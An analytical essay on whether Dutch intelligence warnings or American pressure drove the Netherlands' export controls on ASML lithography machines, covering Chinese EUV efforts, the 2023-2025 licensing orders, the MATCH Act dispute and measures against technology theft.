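In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. It described a secret government programme that Huawei helped coordinate. The team had reverse-engineered ASML's technology, partly with components from older machines, and some recruits worked under false names. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

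If Reuters's unnamed sources are right, the state set the goal, organised the work and hid the people doing it, which makes this the clearest public case of state direction. It is less clear how much of the effort to build the machine involved theft, since recruitment and reverse engineering can both be lawful. Confidential ASML documents in the laboratory would be evidence of theft. The false names suggest that somebody expected trouble, but their purpose could have been to hide the project from the US government as much as from ASML's lawyers.

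China has made progress since then, though more with DUV than with EUV. In July 2026 it began producing its own immersion DUV machines for delivery that year, according to the single source cited in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). In August, James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put planned output at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML, and noted that the EUV prototype had still made no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made, while ASML's light sources run at hundreds of watts. The Chinese light source is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

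*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Financial Times found Huawei is funding Chinese lithography suppliers. The newspaper also found that their leading machine, a DUV model, uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. The lenses must have come from ASML's supply chain or its machines. They could have been taken from old equipment bought second-hand or deliberately diverted, and only diversion would support the services' warnings about evasion of export rules.

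In June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that the US government believed a complete EUV machine might be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The story came from Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the talks. ASML told Tom's Hardware that the claim was baseless.

### The Hague Centre's "very high" rating

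In July 2026 the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies published *Beyond Borders*, which rates the risk of Chinese interference in the Dutch chip sector as "very high". It rates the risk as high for maritime industries and moderate to high for aerospace. The Dutch foreign ministry paid for the study through a research network, but Girardi and Horan are responsible for its conclusions.

They used public sources and mostly anonymous interviews to score each sector from 1 to 5 on eight indicators. Four cover how likely interference is: the sector's importance to China, the record of past targeting, how easy the sector is to get into, and its internal weaknesses. The other four cover the damage it would do to the economy, technology, supply chains and security. The two sets of scores together give the risk.

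The study relies on four cases as evidence of past targeting of Dutch chip companies: XTAL, the NXP hack, the employee who reportedly went to Huawei, and Nexperia. It also cites the MIVD's warnings, so it is not an independent check on them.

The paper also uses "China" to mean state agencies, state companies and private companies alike, arguing that there is "little meaningful distinction" between what alleged private citizens do and what the government does. Its reasons are that Xi Jinping controls the system from the top and that Chinese intelligence officers often pose as private citizens. Those are good reasons for suspicion, but the definition largely decides who was responsible from the start, because it counts a theft for profit the same as a theft on orders. For example, the paper says that XTAL shows Beijing using interference to coerce current and former employees. The trial evidence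 was that an entrepreneur hired his old colleagues, and it is hard to find any coercion in it.

Anna Puglisi of CSET makes a better argument by considering the cases together. She says that each one can look anecdotal, but that over time one can see the hand of the Chinese government. Repeated thefts in fields that Beijing has publicly prioritized are more likely if Beijing is behind some of them. But thefts would also cluster in those fields without any orders, because China's subsidies make the same technologies the most profitable to steal, and ASML has more worth stealing than almost any other company. Four cases, one of them an ownership dispute, provide little evidence for one explanation over the other.

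The rating depends only partly on the known cases. Past targeting is one of the four indicators of probability, so if all four count equally, cutting its score from 5 to 1 would lower the average by only one point. Chips would still be very important to China, and Dutch suppliers and universities would still be fairly easy to approach. A company deciding how carefully to guard its files can therefore take the rating seriously even if every thief so far was working for himself.

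## Did the warnings lead to the export controls?

The Dutch government says it restricted exports of chipmaking machines to protect its own national security. Critics, including ASML executives, say American pressure and economic rivalry were decisive. Intelligence probably helped the government judge the risks, but American pressure better explains when the controls came and which machines they covered. The warnings about theft explain the least, because the government's published reasons concern what customers might do with machines they buy.

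### The controls from 2019 to 2025

EUV machines have long needed an export licence because they are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had granted ASML a licence in 2018 to sell one to a Chinese customer, but had not renewed it in 2019. China has been unable to buy the machines since 2019, as Gore-Langton (2026) notes in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

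On 8 March 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, told parliament that the most advanced immersion DUV machines would need licences too. She explained in her letter (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023) that she did not wait for the Wassenaar countries to agree because they decide by consensus and Russia is a member. She relied instead on an EU regulation that lets a member state control extra dual-use goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Under Dutch law a minister can do this by order, without a new act of parliament.

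The order appeared in the official gazette on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. According to the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), it covered DUV machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or less and align a new pattern with an existing one to within 1.5 nanometres. The order calculates feature size with the usual formula for line width, but sets $k_1$ at 0.25. For an immersion machine that gives:

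$$\frac{0.25 \times 193}{1.35} \approx 36 \text{ nanometres}$$

A 193-nanometre machine needs a numerical aperture of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nanometres, and no lens working in air can exceed 1. The size limit therefore covers only immersion machines, and the alignment limit narrows the control to the newer ones. The Wassenaar list had the same 45-nanometre limit but set $k_1$ at 0.35, which gives these newer machines a resolution of 50 nanometres, so the list did not control them.

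The government later widened the order twice, and part of it then moved into EU law:

| In force | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Licences for the newest immersion DUV machines and some tools that deposit thin layers on wafers |
| 7 September 2024 | Licences for older immersion machines, which align patterns to within 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres |
| 1 April 2025 | Licences for certain measuring, inspection and cleaning tools, more deposition tools, upgrades that speed up immersion machines, and software for optimising DUV masks |
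| 15 November 2025 | The newest immersion machines move to the EU-wide list, while the older ones stay on the Dutch list |

The changes are set out in the Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), its 2025 amendment of the same name and its *intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025). None bans exports. Officials judge each application separately, as the Government of the Netherlands stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The ministry expected few applications, with 24 when the first order took effect and 20 a year after that.

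The 2023 order also lets the government withdraw a licence if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or if foreign and security policy calls for it. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of its newer immersion models, which affected a few customers in China. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for the shipments to stop.

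### The government's account

Schreinemacher gave the clearest version of the government's case in November 2022, during the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (question time). The MP Marieke Koekkoek asked whether the Netherlands should take a first step towards the United States. Schreinemacher replied that she saw any restriction as a Dutch decision about Dutch national security, and that the EUV listing came from an agreement among many countries, not a deal with Washington.

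The Dutch government had a policy on chip exports before the American chip rules of October 2022. In a letter of 1 December 2022, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), Schreinemacher wrote that the cabinet had adopted a framework for these exports on 18 December 2020. The framework had three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid strategic dependence on other countries, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

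According to the same letter, officials assess the risk of an export by looking at the product, its possible uses, the end user and the destination. Their sources include the services' joint threat assessment, published three days before the letter, and AIVD and MIVD reports. In its report on 2022, the MIVD confirms that both services work closely with the Foreign Ministry on export control and supply threat information and technical expertise.

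This is good evidence that the services influence licensing. It is weaker evidence that they prompted the new rules, since officials would want to know a customer's true identity under any rules. The March 2023 letter mentions neither the services nor China, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the June order "country-neutral". Diplomacy may explain both omissions, so they are only weak evidence against the government.

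The closest the letter comes to acknowledging an American role is to say that talks with "international partners" also showed that extra national controls were necessary.

### The case for American pressure

The evidence of American pressure is strongest for EUV. According to Reuters, American officials began their campaign after the Dutch government granted the 2018 licence, and held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, the Americans gave him an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired ASML's technology. The Dutch government decided soon afterwards not to renew the licence.

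The Wassenaar listing cannot explain why the government granted a licence in 2018 but not in 2019, because it required one in both years. The American campaign is the most likely explanation. The Dutch intelligence services may have shared the American view by then, but no public document shows that they did.

The Americans also moved first on DUV. In July 2022 Bloomberg reported that they wanted ASML to stop selling DUV machines to China. Laurens Dassen, leader of the Volt party (not the ASML executive of the same surname), asked Schreinemacher whether the US deputy commerce secretary had requested this on 1 June. In *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Dassen and Schreinemacher, 2022), she declined to say because the conversation was confidential, but she answered yes when asked whether she was allowing for economic motives behind the proposed ban.

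On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip technology to China. An American delegation visited The Hague the following month. By February 2023 the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) was discussing press reports that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to their own limits, and the letter to parliament came in March. *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023), an article in the export law journal WorldECR, says observers had long expected the Dutch rules to mirror the American ones.

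The September 2024 extension followed the same pattern. The US had claimed control over the older immersion machines in October 2023, and ASML said that under the Dutch rule it would apply to the Dutch government, instead of the US government, for those licences. The extension therefore partly took back control that the US had claimed. The next Dutch extension, announced in January 2025, came six weeks after another round of US rules. The AIVD has described the controls as an American aim.

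ASML has criticised the motives for the export controls more than the first Dutch order itself. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), the company said it would need licences for its most advanced immersion machines but expected no material effect on its business. Its executives became more critical as the rules widened. In July 2024 Peter Wennink, who had recently retired as chief executive, told Dutch radio that ideology rather than facts was driving the chip dispute. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, said that September that the American push for controls had become more economically motivated and that the security case was getting harder to make.

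Both men had reason to want fewer restrictions, but Fouquet's point is serious. Older immersion machines make chips for cars and appliances as well as for weapons, and the further the controls extend to older equipment, the more civilian production they restrict. The government could reply that a chipmaker can use repeated exposures to make quite advanced chips on those machines. That is a reason to vet customers, but it hardly settles whether to refuse all of them.

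### What the order of events shows

Both services named semiconductors in their reports on 2022, but these came out in April 2023, about six weeks after the letter to parliament, so they cannot have prompted it. The joint threat assessment of November 2022 could have prompted the letter, and officials were using it by December. But by then almost six months had passed since the reported American request, and the American rules were already in force.

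The influence of secret intelligence is harder to determine. The cabinet informed parliament confidentially about its chip framework in 2020, and MPs had closed briefings on chip exports in December 2022. The services may have been warning ministers about Chinese use of Dutch machines for years before they said anything in public. If so, the public reports came after the advice that mattered, and their publication dates would be a poor guide to the services' influence.

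The two accounts also overlap. If the American intelligence report persuaded Rutte in 2019, he acted both under pressure and because of a security assessment, though not a Dutch one. The sequence of events for EUV in 2019 and DUV in 2023 suggests that the Dutch would not have introduced the same controls at the same time without the American requests. They might have acted later, or more narrowly, under the framework they already had.

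### The American bill of 2026

The dispute over the MATCH Act shows that American pressure doesn't always work. The US bill would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. According to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), allies would have 150 days to comply before their companies faced penalties. As of 5 December, the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the holiday recess. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort, says that keeping the equipment out of China is necessary to stop the country building its own chip industry.

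The bill could end ASML's sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines in China, including spare parts for machines it has already delivered. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, while 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that ASML would lose 10% of its expected revenue in 2028.

The Dutch government has tried to show that it is a reliable partner while opposing the bill. On 19 June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, called the Dutch export checks "incredibly robust" (Nieuws.nl, *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie*, 2026). Four days later he was in Washington to argue against the bill. It was the second such trip by Dutch ministers in a short time, according to NL Times (*Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). There he signed the declaration that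 brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to make chip and AI supply chains less dependent on China. The European Commission joined the same day. Gore-Langton writes that the cabinet hoped its record as a partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions were enough.

In November the Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act bill because of the risks to Dutch sovereignty and the economy (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Sjoerdsma told MPs that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, saying that allies should settle export controls by consultation.

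In 2026 the Dutch government was not tightening its rules, even though the AIVD had just reported that the Chinese threat had broadened and deepened. It was not giving way to American pressure either, so neither the services' warnings nor that pressure alone set Dutch policy. The cost to ASML probably explains much of the government's position, since the bill threatens about a fifth of the company's sales, whereas ASML expected little harm from the 2023 order.

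### Stopping sales and stopping theft

A licence rule lets the government refuse a lawful sale, but it does not keep a hacker out of ASML's network or stop an engineer from copying files. Consistent with this, the explanatory notes to the Dutch orders mention advanced weapons and the need to check end users, but not espionage.

One indirect link between the export controls and theft is reverse engineering, which the MIVD lists among the methods China uses to acquire technology that needs no export licence. Requiring a licence can prevent the reverse engineering of new models by keeping them out of China, but it doesn't protect machines already delivered. The Chinese EUV prototype reportedly contains parts from older machines.

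The other link is that the orders cover software and technical know-how as well as machines. An employee who sends controlled drawings to China without a licence breaks export law, even if nobody can prove a foreign state was involved. Since April 2025 the licence requirement has also covered software for optimising DUV masks, the same field as the code XTAL stole from ASML's subsidiary. This gives prosecutors another possible charge, but it may not deter someone already willing to steal trade secrets.

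Export controls may also make theft more attractive, as the MIVD has warned. The EUV prototype is the best evidence for this, since China set out to build a machine it could not buy. But controls did not create the motive, because the XTAL theft took place in 2015 and hackers entered NXP's network in 2017, both before the Dutch withheld the EUV licence.

ASML makes a related argument about lawful competition, that the MATCH Act is a bad idea because a forced cut-off would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). This is somewhat at odds with Fouquet's remark in October that he saw no notable progress among Chinese rivals, after seven years without EUV. Still, a ban on servicing would be much harsher than any measure so far. Chinese factories would have to learn to maintain hundreds of complex machines themselves, and would have even more reason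 to recruit ASML's engineers.

### Measures against the other routes

Other Dutch measures more directly address the methods the services describe. An investment screening act lets the government review takeovers of companies with sensitive technology, and the MIVD says both services have checked planned deals at the economic affairs ministry's request. The government has to keep the list of sensitive technologies current, and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, urged it in the Staatscourant (2023) to monitor the list continuously. In August 2026, the cabinet proposed a law to help counter hacking by simplifying the approvals the services need before they act. Parliament still has to approve the law. *荷兰污蔑：我们有阿斯麦，中国总想偷* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report published by 观察者网, says Prime Minister Rob Jetten cited Chinese attempts to obtain Dutch companies' data and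 the defence minister said the law would make the services more effective.

The government has moved much more slowly on screening researchers. Since 2022 it has been working on a bill to vet master's students and researchers who want to work in sensitive fields. The MIVD helped draft it, and in May 2023 the education minister agreed that the service's latest report made it more urgent, as *Vragen van het lid Van der Woude (VVD)* (Van der Woude and Dijkgraaf, 2023) records. Universities object that vetting would be expensive, stifle the international cooperation that research depends on, and give a "false sense of security", according to Cursor's *AIVD continues to warn against knowledge theft*. Their last point is partly right, because a background check cannot predict whether Beijing will put pressure on a student years later. But it could catch existing military ties, and Delta's *The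 AIVD continues to warn against the theft of knowledge* says the university paper's investigation found that dozens of Chinese military scientists had done doctoral research in Delft. In April 2026 the education minister said the bill would not reach parliament that year. The DUV order, by contrast, took less than four months from announcement to publication, though a ministerial order is far simpler than a law on vetting people. The services' warnings about researchers were at least as specific as those about chips, but on their own they have not been enough to produce a law.
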